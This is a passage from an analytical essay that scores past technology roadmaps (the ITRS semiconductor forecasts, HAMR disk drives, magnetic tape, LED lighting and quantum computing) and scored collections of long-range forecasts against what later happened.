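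The 2005 edition still tied growth in clock speed to the maximum speed of transistors, although the fastest PC processors had been stuck at 3.8 GHz since 2004. In July 2005 Robert Doering of Texas Instruments, a member of the roadmap committee, called the proposals for that edition "significantly more aggressive than previous versions on several key scaling parameters" (*Chip Industry Entering New Era*, 2005). He was not referring to clock speed in particular, but his remark shows that the committee was not generally scaling back its plans.

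In 2007 the ITRS corrected its forecast. It restarted the table from 4.7 GHz, half of what it had forecast in 2003 for that year, and cut growth from about 17% to 8% a year. A note under the table attributes the change to the recent slowdown and the need to keep chips within 200 W. The 2007 edition also raised its forecasts of supply voltage. Even 8% was too high, since the fastest clock speeds rose by only 1.4% a year between 2007 and 2022.

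By the 2011 edition, forecast growth had fallen to about 4% a year, although the committee had also changed its measure of frequency by then. Bernd Hoefflinger, a semiconductor engineer who has written on the history of the ITRS, describes the forecasts as falling from 41% a year in 2001 to 4% in 2013. The 41% corresponds to the historical doubling every two years, but the published 2001 tables already forecast slower growth: 32% a year until 2005 and 21% a year on average to 2016.

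From 2001 the ITRS listed reasons why clock speeds could no longer double with every node, but it did not include the maximum power a chip could dissipate until 2007. This omission is hard to explain. The list had three reasons in 2001 and four in 2003 and 2005, and heat appeared in them only as an argument against dividing the work into very many steps.

The committee almost certainly knew about the problem. The 2001 edition stated that higher frequencies were driving up power consumption, and Kahng's slides called for a 25-fold improvement in power management by 2016. But the 2001 tables dealt with this by raising the power allowed for a high-performance chip from 130 W in 2001 to 190 W in 2007 and 288 W in 2016. Different working groups supplied the rows for frequency, voltage and power, and each row looked feasible if the targets in the others were met.

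It is also unclear whether the old figures were mistaken forecasts or ambitious targets that the committee kept until it had to give them up. One reason to think they were targets is the way the committee built the table. Kahng described the 17% yearly gain in transistor speed as a goal and listed "requirement" against "prediction" among the tensions within the ITRS. Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008) likewise explains that the 2007 edition's transistor projections start from the performance and leakage to be achieved. A clock speed calculated from such a goal is also a target.

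The 2007 revision suggests that the committee nonetheless meant the clock row as a forecast. The committee kept the 17% goal for transistors and lowered only the clock speed, citing the recent slowdown in processors. That slowdown would have been no reason to change a pure target. Most likely, the row began as the consequence of a target, and both the committee and the roadmap's users came to treat it as a forecast.

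### How 193 nm light outlasted its successors

The ITRS also forecast how the industry would make chips. In lithography, a machine shines light through a patterned mask and a lens onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The smallest half-pitch it can print in one exposure is k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures the range of angles over which the lens focuses light, and k₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. In 2001 the newest machines used 193 nm light, and the obvious next step was a shorter wavelength.

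Kahng's slides include the 2001 timetable of candidate methods. The last column shows what leading memory makers later used at roughly each size.

| Node and year in the 2001 ITRS | Candidates in the timetable | Light used in production |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm, 2004 | 193 nm, 157 nm, ion, electron or X-ray methods | 193 nm |
| 65 nm, 2007 | 157 nm, EUV, ion, electron or X-ray methods, printing without masks | 193 nm |
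| 45 nm, 2010 | As for 65 nm, without 157 nm | 193 nm through water |
| 32 nm, 2013 | As for 45 nm | 193 nm through water, double patterning |
| 22 nm, 2016 | EUV, ion, electron or X-ray methods, "innovation" | 193 nm through water, multiple patterning |

The timetable did not include 193 nm light at any node after 90 nm, so none of its candidates for the three nodes from 65 nm to 32 nm became the industry's main method. DRAM makers still reached all three sizes on time or slightly early. For 22 nm, the committee had left room for "innovation".

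The 157 nm machines failed because of problems with materials. Ordinary lens glass absorbs light of that wavelength, so the lenses had to be made from calcium fluoride crystals. The 2001 list of difficult challenges already included the yield, cost and quality of these crystals, along with the masks and the light-sensitive coatings. Solving all these problems would have shortened the wavelength by less than a fifth.

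In 2002 Burn Lin of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC argued for putting water between the lens and the wafer. In water, 193 nm light has a wavelength of about 134 nm, shorter than that of 157 nm light in air, and chip makers could keep using the existing lasers, masks and lens glass. Intel dropped 157 nm from its plans in 2003, and immersion machines went into volume production later in the decade. With the highest practical NA of 1.35, the formula gives a limit of 36 nm for a single exposure.

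Double patterning got past that limit. In one version, a manufacturer prints every second line, then fills in the missing lines with a second exposure. Other versions grow a thin layer on both sides of each printed line and use these layers as the new pattern, which doubles the number of lines without a second exposure. Repeating the process halves the spacing again. The extra steps cost money, and any misalignment between two exposures changes the width of the gaps. In 2007 the ITRS warned that the methods for controlling double patterning were not ready for its rapid introduction. Intel's trouble with its 10 nm process later showed how difficult multiple patterning could become.

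### EUV forecasts from 2001 to 2006

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of 193 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and focuses the light with mirrors. A laser produces the light by heating droplets of tin until they glow. For years these sources were far too weak to expose wafers at a useful speed.

The 2001 timetable named EUV as a candidate from 2007. According to one account, the date expected in 2003 was 2009; in 2005 it was 2011, and in 2006 it was 2013. The lithography chapters would be the best check on those three dates. Other parts of the ITRS are at least consistent with them, because the 2001 date fits the series and the 2007 edition listed EUV simulation among its challenges for features of 22 nm and above. The first commercial products made with EUV, smartphone processors, went on sale in 2019.

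| Forecast made in | EUV expected in | Horizon | Late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2007 at the earliest | 6 years | 12 years |
| 2003 | 2009 | 6 years | 10 years |
| 2005 | 2011 | 6 years | 8 years |
| 2006 | 2013 | 7 years | 6 years |

Over the five years between the first forecast and the last, the expected wait for EUV stayed at six or seven years. The real waits were 18, 16, 14 and 13 years, so each forecast allowed between a third and just over half of the time needed. Revising the date reduced the error, but a reader who had noticed by 2006 that the expected wait was not getting shorter would have had good reason to distrust the new date.

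These scores are harsh in one respect. The timetable listed "potential solutions", and naming EUV as a candidate for 2007 is a weaker claim than forecasting production that year. The success of 193 nm light also made EUV less urgent, since chip makers could keep shrinking features without it while they waited for better EUV sources. But suppliers had to start work on machines and materials years ahead, and they used the candidate list to decide which ones to develop.

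### Why 450 mm wafers never arrived

Chip makers process many chips at once on a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. Around 2001 they began to move from wafers 200 mm in diameter to 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area. The ITRS forecast a second increase of the same proportion, to 450 mm.

| Source | Expected start of 450 mm production |
|---|---|
| 2001 ITRS | 2013 |
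| 2003 ITRS | 2011 to 2012 |
| 2007 ITRS | 2012, alongside 300 mm until 2015 |
| Allan, 2010 | 2014 to 2016, after pilot lines in 2012 |

The expected date for 450 mm wafers hardly moved for most of the decade, unlike that for EUV. In 2007 the ITRS still put first production five years away and showed 450 mm as the only wafer size from 2016. The slides in Allan (2010) gave a later range, but it was still only four to six years away. Intel, Samsung and TSMC had agreed in 2008 to work towards a pilot line by 2012, and a research consortium in Albany, New York, tested equipment. ASML, the main supplier of lithography machines, suspended its 450 mm work in 2013. The consortium closed after 2016, and chip makers have stayed with 300 mm.

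The roadmap's wording helps explain the failure. It dated the change to 450 mm wafers by when the industry would "require" it to keep reducing the cost of each transistor or memory bit, but did not say who would pay. Equipment suppliers would have had to redesign nearly every machine in a factory, then sell fewer of them because each handled more silicon. Only a few chip makers were large enough to benefit. No physical obstacle comparable to leakage prevented the change, so an engineer could have correctly judged 450 mm wafers feasible without being able to predict whether the industry would adopt them.

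The 2001 edition also described larger wafers as a fallback that the industry would need sooner if lithography or chip design fell behind schedule. Half-pitch stayed on schedule, so lithography never made larger wafers more urgent.

Chip design did fall behind. The area of a DRAM cell, which stores one bit, is a multiple of the half-pitch squared. In 2001 the ITRS expected designers to reduce that multiple from 8 to 6 in 2003 and to 4 in 2011. In 2003 it postponed the step to 6 until 2008. In 2007 it dated that step to 2006 and no longer forecast any further reduction through 2022, the last year in its tables. At a given half-pitch, a cell with a multiple of 6 is 50% larger than one with a multiple of 4. Forecasts of memory capacity could therefore be too high even if the half-pitch forecasts they were based on were right.

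### Feature size and clock speed compared

Feature size stayed close to schedule because engineers had several ways to shrink it. When 157 nm light failed and EUV was late, they could put water between the lens and the wafer, print the pattern in several passes and improve the masks. These improvements came from different suppliers and did not all depend on the same discovery. Clock speed depended much more on lowering the voltage, and no one found a substitute for that. Extra cores let a chip do more work in total, but they did not make a single sequence of instructions run faster.

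A forecast's value to a company therefore also depended on what the company made. In 2001 a supplier of wafer-inspection equipment could safely prepare for 65 nm features in 2007, since it would have to measure them whatever method the industry used to print them. A supplier of calcium fluoride lenses that relied on the same date lost its market, even though the date was exactly right, because the industry printed the features another way.

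## Roadmaps for disk drives, magnetic tape, LED lighting and quantum computers

Four other industries have published goals for years that have now passed. IBM met its qubit-count goals in three successive years, while disk-drive makers missed their 2025 density goal by a factor of more than five. How far ahead the goals were set explains only part of that difference. Some of the worst misses were on goals set one to five years ahead, and most of those goals depended on a technique that nobody had yet turned into a product.

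### Disk drives

Disk makers measure progress by areal density, the number of bits stored on a square inch of disk. In late 2014 the Advanced Storage Technology Consortium (ASTC), an industry research group, published a roadmap that reached 10 terabits per square inch in 2025. The density at the time was 0.86 terabits, according to Computerworld, and the largest drive held 10 terabytes (TB). Tom Coughlin, an industry analyst, estimated that the planned density would allow a 100 TB drive.

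*Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (AIwire, 2014) gave the planned growth as 30% a year. Growth at that rate from 2014 would have led to about 15 terabits by 2025, so the plan must have assumed slower growth at first. *Storage Technology Roadmaps* (DSHR's Blog, 2015) describes a version that Robert Fontana of IBM presented a year later, in which density rose slowly until 2017 and then grew by 30% a year. The faster growth depended on two new techniques. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) was due by 2017, and bit-patterned media, which hold each bit on its own tiny magnetic island, were due in about 2021.

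Very small bits on a disk can flip by themselves, so engineers use a magnetic material that is harder to change. The write head is then too weak to write to it. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) solves this with a laser that heats the spot for less than a nanosecond, weakening its magnetism just long enough for the head to write. Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives* dates Seagate's first work on the technique to the late 1990s and its prototype to 2012.

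The industry forecast HAMR's arrival many times. DSHR's Blog (2016) reproduces a 2008 Seagate slide that shows HAMR taking over in 2009. Munce (2013), of the drive maker HGST, said the industry expected it in 2016 or 2017. KitGuru's *Industry consortium predicts 100TB hard drives in 2025* covers the 2014 roadmap, and the consortium's 2016 edition kept the same date. Slides from IEEE (2017) include the remark that HAMR "keeps getting pushed out" and move it again. The table scores these forecasts against 2024, when Seagate introduced its first true HAMR products, according to Maruccia's *Seagate is now shipping HAMR disk drives holding up to 44TB*.

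| Forecast made in | Forecast arrival of HAMR | Forecast wait | Late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2009 | 1 year | 15 years |
| 2013 | 2016 or 2017 | 3 or 4 years | 7 or 8 years |
| 2014 | 2017 | 3 years | 7 years |
| 2016 | 2017 | 1 year | 7 years |
| 2017 | 2018 or 2019 | 1 or 2 years | 5 or 6 years |

The museum dates the arrival to 2023, which would make every error a year smaller, and selected customers had samples in 2022. The forecasts were still too early by either date. As with EUV lithography, the predicted arrival of HAMR stayed roughly the same length of time away, but that time was much shorter. A customer in 2016 might reasonably have trusted a date only a year away, especially as working prototypes had existed for four years. DSHR's Blog attributes the slippage to the cost of moving from a laboratory demonstration to volume production, which rises steeply as a technology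 nears its physical limits.

The density in 2025 has to be estimated from capacity per disk. *AI Driven Mass Storage Evolution* (El Batal and Prohofsky, 2025) gives 2.4 TB per disk for a conventional 24 TB drive, and the museum puts the limit of conventional recording near 1.2 terabits per square inch. Seagate's largest drive in 2025 held 36 TB on ten disks, or 3.6 TB per disk, so its density was about 1.8 terabits per square inch. The forecast was 5.5 times too high.

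The capacity forecast was only 2.8 times too high, because drive makers had also added space by filling drives with helium, which let them fit in more disks. Seagate's slogan in 2014 was "20TB by 2020", although its technology chief called that just a target, and the company believed HAMR could deliver 30 TB by then. Drives with 20 TB went on sale in 2020 and 2021, mostly using older recording methods. Drives with 30 TB needed HAMR, and customers could not buy them until 2024.

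A naive forecast that extended recent growth would have been much more accurate than the 2014 roadmap. The museum puts annual density growth since about 2010 in the single digits. Even at 9% a year, 0.86 terabits would have grown to 2.2 by 2025, about a fifth above the actual figure. The 2001 ITRS improved on the naive forecast for DRAM by predicting a slowdown, whereas the disk consortium expected growth to speed up as soon as HAMR arrived. By 2017 the industry had cut its growth target to about 15% a year, still roughly twice the rate it achieved between 2014 and 2025.

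The dates became more dependable once HAMR drives were on sale. In March 2026, Seagate (2026) announced that two large cloud companies had qualified its drives of up to 44 TB. Plans from 2023 called for 50 TB drives by 2026, but by July 2026 the company was aiming for 2027, according to TechSpot's *Seagate aims to launch 50TB HAMR hard drives in 2027* (2026). The three-year forecast had slipped by about a year.

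The 100 TB drive is still a goal. Blocks and Files' *Seagate HAMRs out production deal for 44TB Mozaic4+ drives with hyperscaler* (2026) describes Seagate's plan to build it from ten 10 TB disks. By the same estimate as above, these disks need about 5 terabits per square inch, half the density in the ASTC roadmap. The 2025 timeline that El Batal and Prohofsky presented runs to 2033, and its last step is "80+TB". Bit-patterned media, due in 2021, have not reached the market either.

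### Magnetic tape

The roadmap for tape looked much safer because tape makers store bits far less densely than disk makers and can therefore borrow methods that already work on disks. In 2015, DSHR's Blog estimated that tape lagged disk by about eight years, so it judged the tape roadmap "very credible", while mocking the one for disks. The tape roadmap projected a 48 TB cartridge around 2022, in the tenth generation of LTO, the format that several tape companies share.

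LTO missed the date. Its ninth generation, released in 2021, held 18 TB, and its tenth, released in 2025, held 30 TB. A 40 TB cartridge followed in 2026. But IBM also makes tape drives in its own format, and it released a 50 TB cartridge for them in 2023. The forecast was therefore off by one year if judged by the highest-capacity tape on sale, or by at least four if judged by the tape most customers buy.

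The LTO companies' roadmap lists tape capacities by generation without dates, so the companies can miss a planned capacity but not a deadline. Fujifilm's *State of the Tape Industry 2017* (2017) lists 60 TB for the ninth generation and 480 TB for the twelfth. These figures are for compressed data and are 2.5 times what the tape physically holds, so the ninth generation should have stored 24 TB uncompressed. Three years later, Tape Storage Council (2020) gave 360 TB for the twelfth generation, eight times the ninth, which implies 45 TB compressed and 18 TB uncompressed for the ninth. The companies had lowered the whole series by a quarter but still planned to double capacity with each generation. The tenth generation should then have held 36 TB uncompressed, but it held less than that at launch.

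The Information Storage Industry Consortium (INSIC) produces roadmaps with dated targets for tape. *Tape and the Cloud* (Decad and Fontana, 2019) compared the 2015 roadmap with the products of the following four years and concluded that the products validated it. Decad and Fontana both worked for IBM, which makes the drives, but the capacities are public and matched the roadmap well. IBM's largest cartridge at the time held 20 TB.

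INSIC's 2019 edition was bolder, with a goal of 723 TB per cartridge in 2029. Fujifilm's *Future Tape Technology* reports that goal and growth of 34% a year, the average since 1994. A conference abstract hosted by CERN, the physics laboratory, gives 40% a year for the same roadmap and a density of 278 gigabits per square inch in 2029. Starting from 20 TB, ten years of growth at 34% leads to about 370 TB and at 40% to about 580 TB, both short of the goal. The contributors presumably also counted on other gains, such as longer tape in each cartridge.

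That goal is not due for three years, but progress towards it can already be measured. Capacity grew by 26% a year from 20 TB in 2019 to 50 TB in 2023. To reach 723 TB in 2029, it would have to grow by 56% a year from 2023. Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn had already measured growth in LTO density at about 25% a year, with no sign of slowing, in *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*.

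Money is a more likely cause of the shortfall than physics. Researchers had already recorded 317 gigabits per square inch on an experimental tape, more than the 2029 goal, and conventional disks store data at over four times the density of that goal. DSHR's Blog had warned that tape was losing customers, that suppliers of the tape itself were leaving and that only three makers of tape systems remained. An industry with few buyers has less reason to pay for a new generation every two or three years. The critic who correctly judged the disk roadmap from its history of delays was too optimistic about tape because he mainly asked whether the technology would work.

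### LED lighting

From the 2000s, the US Department of Energy published roadmaps for LED lighting. They set yearly targets for efficacy, the amount of light per watt of electricity, and for price per thousand lumens, which is a little more light than an old 60-watt bulb gives. The targets for 2008 included 80 lumens per watt, $25 per thousand lumens, a life of 50,000 hours and a warm-white colour.

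In 2009 the department concluded that manufacturers were achieving its targets, but not all in the same light fitting. Scoring each target separately would count every one as met, even though builders could not yet buy lights that were cheap, efficient, warm in colour and long-lasting. The ITRS tables for clock speed, voltage and power had a similar weakness.

Buildings' *DOE publishes updated R&D plan for solid-state lighting* (2010) reported that the 2010 plan forecast LED packages approaching 200 lumens per watt. A package is the LED chip with its phosphor coating and housing, before it is built into a lamp. The plan's projections ran to 2020, and by 2017 Samsung was selling a package rated at 220 lumens per watt. Prices also fell quickly, to a few dollars per thousand lumens by the mid-2010s.

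Those ratings somewhat overstate the efficiency of LED lighting in use. An LED is most efficient at a low current, so a manufacturer can raise the rating by running each package at a lower current and using more of them. Lamps also lose light in their covers and energy in their power supplies. An analysis of products on sale, reported by LightDirectory, projected that average lamps and fittings would stay well below the department's thresholds through 2017, while the best products might soon meet them. It also projected that lamp prices would fall by about 55% over the same period. The department's forecasts were thus a good guide to the leading packages but a less reliable guide to what an ordinary customer would find in a shop.

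The LED goals were easier to meet than those for HAMR in one important way. White LEDs were already on sale when the department set the targets, and engineers could raise efficacy by reducing any of several separate losses, whether in the chip, the phosphor that turns blue light into white, or the housing that traps some of the light.

The department also helped make its forecasts come true. Engineers from GE and the LED maker Cree attended the meetings behind the US Department of Energy's *Multi-Year Program Plan* (2010), and the programme used the plan to decide which research to fund. The US Department of Energy's *Multi-Year Program Plan* (2014) credits these projects with advances that might not have happened otherwise. The scores don't show how much of the accuracy came from foresight rather than funding.

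### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1 that even a slight disturbance can destroy. The standard way to protect it is error correction, in which engineers spread the information of one "logical" qubit over several physical qubits, then repeatedly check for errors and repair them. This works only if each operation is precise enough that the checks remove more errors than they add.

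In 2002 a panel of physicists wrote a roadmap for the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Its goals appear in an updated edition, *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (Hughes, Doolen and colleagues, 2004). By 2007 researchers were to encode a logical qubit, correct its errors repeatedly and transfer its state to another set of qubits, using around ten physical qubits. By 2012 they were to run a concatenated code, in which one layer of error correction protects another, on around 50 physical qubits. A machine of that size would also approach the limit of what ordinary computers can simulate.

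The panel called its 2012 objective "a desired outcome, not a prediction", but in the same document it called small-scale fault-tolerant computing within a decade "realistic to predict". Most readers who sent comments found the goals ambitious yet attainable, and the panel considered whether it should have been more aggressive.

Researchers missed both dates. In 2011 a group in Innsbruck repeatedly corrected errors on three trapped ions, but only one of the two basic kinds. In 2021 a team at Honeywell repeatedly corrected both kinds, fourteen years after the target date. The Honeywell machine had ten qubits, as the panel had estimated. Physicists had been able to control that many for years, so the delay came from making the operations precise enough. Chips with about 50 qubits appeared between 2017 and 2019, five to seven years late and without error correction.

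The panel had foreseen part of the difficulty and refused to pick a winner among the competing kinds of hardware, noting that "the ultimate technology may not have even been invented yet". It graded each kind on its promise and, separately, on the steps it had already achieved. Nuclear magnetic resonance, which uses the spins of atomic nuclei in a liquid, had achieved many of the steps, so a score based on those alone would have favoured it, even though the panel thought it unlikely to lead to a large machine. The panel also admitted that it could not schedule theoretical breakthroughs.

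IBM chose goals that were much easier to check. In 2020, when its largest processor had 65 qubits, it promised processors with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023 (IBM, 2020). It released all three on time and lists them among its accomplishments (IBM, 2024). This was a hard engineering task for a company that designs and makes its own chips, but the tools for it existed: denser wiring, larger refrigerators and better control electronics.

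The largest chip did less than IBM had hoped. In 2020 the company called it an "inflection point" that would mark its ability to use error correction, and Fortune (2020) suggested that it might be IBM's first truly useful quantum computer for businesses. When the chip arrived, IBM said it performed about as well as the 433-qubit chip. The company instead promoted a new 133-qubit processor, which performed three to five times better than its 127-qubit predecessor. IBM's roadmap now also gives the number of operations a machine can run, which is a better guide to useful work than the number of qubits.

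IBM missed its next target, which Fudzilla (2022) reported as a system of more than 4,000 qubits by 2025. The company shifted its focus from size to quality, and the main processor it introduced in late 2025 had 120 qubits. That may have been the right decision, since a 4,000-qubit machine with the old error rates would have been of little use. IBM now plans to build a fault-tolerant computer with 200 logical qubits in 2029, but meeting that date depends on error correction working at a scale that nobody has yet demonstrated.

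### The four cases compared

The table gives the main goals whose dates have passed. The year in brackets is when the forecast was made.

| Goal | Horizon | Forecast date | Actual | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMR disk drives (2014) | 3 years | 2017 | 2024 | 7 years late |
| Disk density of 10 terabits per square inch (2014) | 11 years | 2025 | About 1.8 terabits in 2025 | Not reached by 2026 |
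| 48 TB tape cartridge (2015) | 7 years | About 2022 | 50 TB from IBM in 2023, LTO at 40 TB in 2026 | 1 year late, or at least 4 for LTO |
| LED package near 200 lumens per watt (2010) | Up to 10 years | By 2020 | By 2017, at low current | Not late |
| Repeated quantum error correction (2002) | 5 years | 2007 | 2011 for one kind of error, 2021 for both | 4 or 14 years late |
| About 50 qubits with error correction (2002) | 10 years | 2012 | 50 qubits in 2017 to 2019, without it | More than 5 years late |
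| IBM chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits (2020) | 1 to 3 years | 2021 to 2023 | 2021 to 2023 | On time |
| IBM system with 4,000 qubits (2022) | 3 years | 2025 | Not built by the end of 2025 | Not reached |

These industries follow the semiconductor pattern only partly. Within each industry, distant goals generally fared worse than near ones, but a ten-year forecast for LEDs was more accurate than a one-year forecast for HAMR. None of these industries beat its roadmap for as long as DRAM makers beat theirs.

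The goals that companies met on time needed only techniques they already had. HAMR and quantum error correction each depended on an unsolved problem, and the roadmaps gave a date for the solution without good grounds. A reader could often have spotted such entries in advance. The disk roadmap tied its faster growth to a product that had never been sold, and the quantum panel listed the precision required beside the much lower precision achieved so far. This distinction is not enough on its own, as tape and IBM's 4,000-qubit system show, because a company can also fail to build something feasible when too few customers want it or when its engineers find a better use for their time.

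This section covers four industries because their roadmaps are well known. They can show how widely outcomes vary, but not how often roadmaps succeed. Choosing other industries, or other goals within these four, could make roadmaps look more or less reliable.

Some evaluations judge roadmaps by whether people acted on them, rather than by their accuracy. *Technology roadmaps* (2013) examined whether the organisations addressed by four renewable energy roadmaps had turned the objectives into actions or policies. It identified a type of roadmap that several organisations write together, chiefly to persuade a government to act. By that standard, a roadmap can succeed even if every date in it is wrong, as long as the money and the policies follow. The quantum panel judged its own work partly in this way. In the 2004 edition, after just over a year's experience with the first, the panel said that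 one of the roadmap's most useful features was that its targets and timeline had "focused attention and inspired debate".

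## Scored collections of past forecasts

Roadmaps cover only a few industries. To learn how often technology forecasts come true in general, researchers have collected hundreds of old forecasts from many fields and scored them by the same rules. In the largest collection, short-range forecasts came true more often than long-range ones. But a later study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead found that accuracy did not keep declining over longer periods, and a set of military forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead did well. These results are partly explained by how the graders defined a successful forecast and by the kinds of questions people choose to answer about the distant future.

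### Technology forecasts scored for the Pentagon

In the early 2010s the US Department of Defense wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. The Tauri Group, a consulting firm that later became Bryce, searched old publications for forecasts and checked which had come true. The analysts kept a forecast only if it named a technology, an event and a time, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). They verified 310 forecasts in the first round. In 2012 Carie Mullins extended the work to 300 documents, which yielded 2,279 forecasts. Of these, 2,092 were specific enough to assess, and her team found evidence to determine whether 1,055 had come true.

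The firm's analysts also published their findings in a journal article, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). They tested nine attributes of each forecast, including its method, horizon, field and the type of publication it came from. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they had shorter horizons or used quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend.

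A statistically significant effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be small. In the 2012 data, forecasts a few years ahead were more accurate than medium-range and long-range ones, yet New Space Economy reports that Mullins could not build a model that predicted accuracy from the forecasts' attributes. Knowing a forecast's horizon and method therefore left most of the outcome unexplained.

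The sample may also make forecasters look more accurate than they were. The team could determine the outcome of only about half of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess. The rest may contain more misses, because a technology that reaches the market leaves product announcements and sales figures, while one that fails often leaves no record of its failure.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters overestimated the time an event would take as often as they underestimated it. But DRAM makers beat their roadmaps for years, and HAMR disk drives missed every date. An average over many fields can hide a persistent bias within each one, so someone planning around a roadmap will learn more from that industry's own record.

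### Forecasts ten to 36 years ahead

Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, commissioned a new study from the same firm to test whether these results held for distant forecasts outside technology. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took forecasts made at least ten years ahead from 16 documents chosen by Open Philanthropy, including *The Limits to Growth*, two NASA studies and several United Nations reports. Less than a third of the forecasts were about technology, and the rest covered population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources. Mullins verified 435 forecasts and used 423 in the statistical tests, after dropping twelve that had missed by more than 23 years.

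A forecast counted as a hit if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon, before or after the predicted date. A ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years, and a thirty-year forecast by up to nine. Mullins compared the results with a random guess, which would succeed 21% of the time if an event were equally likely in any year of a 59-year span. The last column below shows the random-guess rate for each horizon, based on the same reasoning.

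| Horizon | Hits | Hit rate | Allowed error | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 3 years | 12% |
| 11 to 20 years | 42 of 124 | 34% | 3 to 6 years | 13 to 22% |
| 21 to 36 years | 94 of 252 | 37% | 6 to 11 years | 23 to 38% |

The hit rate hardly changes with how far ahead the forecasts looked, and Mullins concluded that no range of years was more accurate than another. But the allowed error grows in proportion to the horizon, so a steady hit rate means that errors measured in years grew too. The ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as random guesses, while the most distant ones may hardly have done better than chance. A window eighteen years wide would be of little use to a company that has to order equipment for a particular year.

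The comparison with guessing is rough, because nobody knows the right span of years for an event that may never happen. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* calls the random-guess model in this study and in the 2013 paper unconvincing. Luke Muehlhauser, the researcher who wrote that page, also objects that the study treated every statement as a forecast of when something would first happen. This can give odd results for statements about the level of a quantity in a given year. In 1980, for example, forecasters expected 6.35 billion people in 2000. The world reached that number about three years late, well inside a six-year window, but most readers would want to know how far off the forecast was in 2000.

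Forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 38% for computer models, 31% for scenarios and 17% for expert opinion. This ranking is uncertain because each figure comes from only a few documents, and results within a method varied widely. Only three documents extended measured trends, and their success rates ranged from 20% for a UN farming study to 68% for NASA's *Outlook for Space*. With so few documents, the subject and the care of the forecasters could matter as much as the method.

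Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND Corporation study. RAND questioned its experts in several anonymous rounds, a procedure called the Delphi method. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), RAND asked them to list breakthroughs they considered urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. The experts could therefore have listed wishes as well as expectations, much as the ITRS mixed requirements with forecasts, so the low score may reflect the wording of the question more than the experts' ability to forecast.

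The report's claim that every method beat a random guess is also wrong for expert opinion. Mullins's test failed a method only if its success rate was clearly below 21%. The experts' success rate was 17%, which with 58 forecasts was not clearly below 21%, so they passed. This result shows only that they may have been as good as a guess.

The study also did not support the 2013 inference by Fye and colleagues that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. In the 2018 sample, 52 of 78 events forecast from measured trends had happened at some point, compared with 19 of 58 forecast by experts. The experts were also worse on timing, with an average error of ten years against a little over five. Those of their events that did happen arrived an average of six years earlier than forecast. This average makes the experts look too cautious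 because it leaves out the two thirds of their events that had not happened.

### Forecasts made in 1967 and the 1990s

The best-known list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a US research organisation. It named a hundred innovations as very likely by the end of the century. After the century ended, Albright asked eight experts in science and technology to rate them for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002).

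Each judge rated the forecasts from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made no sense. A 3 meant that the innovation had not happened yet. A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% passed. The rule could be lenient, since a forecast with four ratings of 1 and four of 3 would pass even though half the judges thought it had not come true.

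About 80% of the forecasts for computers and communication were correct, while every other field scored below about 50%. Albright attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967: computing was becoming more capable and cheaper, and falling costs made further innovation cheaper and allowed more people to learn and contribute. The judges gave good ratings to "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts to homes, and poor ones to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

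Computer forecasts also did unusually well in the Pentagon collection, and Fye and colleagues could not explain why from their data. Two separate samples therefore suggest that the field can matter more than how far ahead a forecast is made. The kind of statement matters as well, because someone can be right about the direction of computing for decades and still get almost every figure wrong. "Pervasive business use" specified no level and no date before 2000, whereas the ITRS had to give a clock speed for a particular year and missed it by a factor of five.

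Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers a weaker reading, in which they gave most of the innovations a probability between 65 and 90%, but a second list in the book is evidence against it. It contains 25 innovations that they described as "substantially less likely" and as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, odds of five to one, is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list more likely than that. Elsewhere in the book, they warned that studies looking more than five or ten years ahead are usually very uncertain.

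In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) examined 1990s forecasts of what armed forces would have by 2020, from unmanned vehicles to guns and missiles. They judged these forecasts fairly accurate, which seems to contradict the finding that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look.

The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because the study covers only long horizons. It can show that some forecasts do well at 20 or 30 years, but not whether the same writers would have done better at five. Military equipment also takes a long time to develop and stays in service for decades. Many systems in use in 2020 already existed in some form in the 1990s, so knowing the programmes of the time helped writers predict them. Chip makers, by contrast, replaced their processes every two or three years, so a 20-year forecast had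 to cover seven or more generations.

### Futurists and their graders

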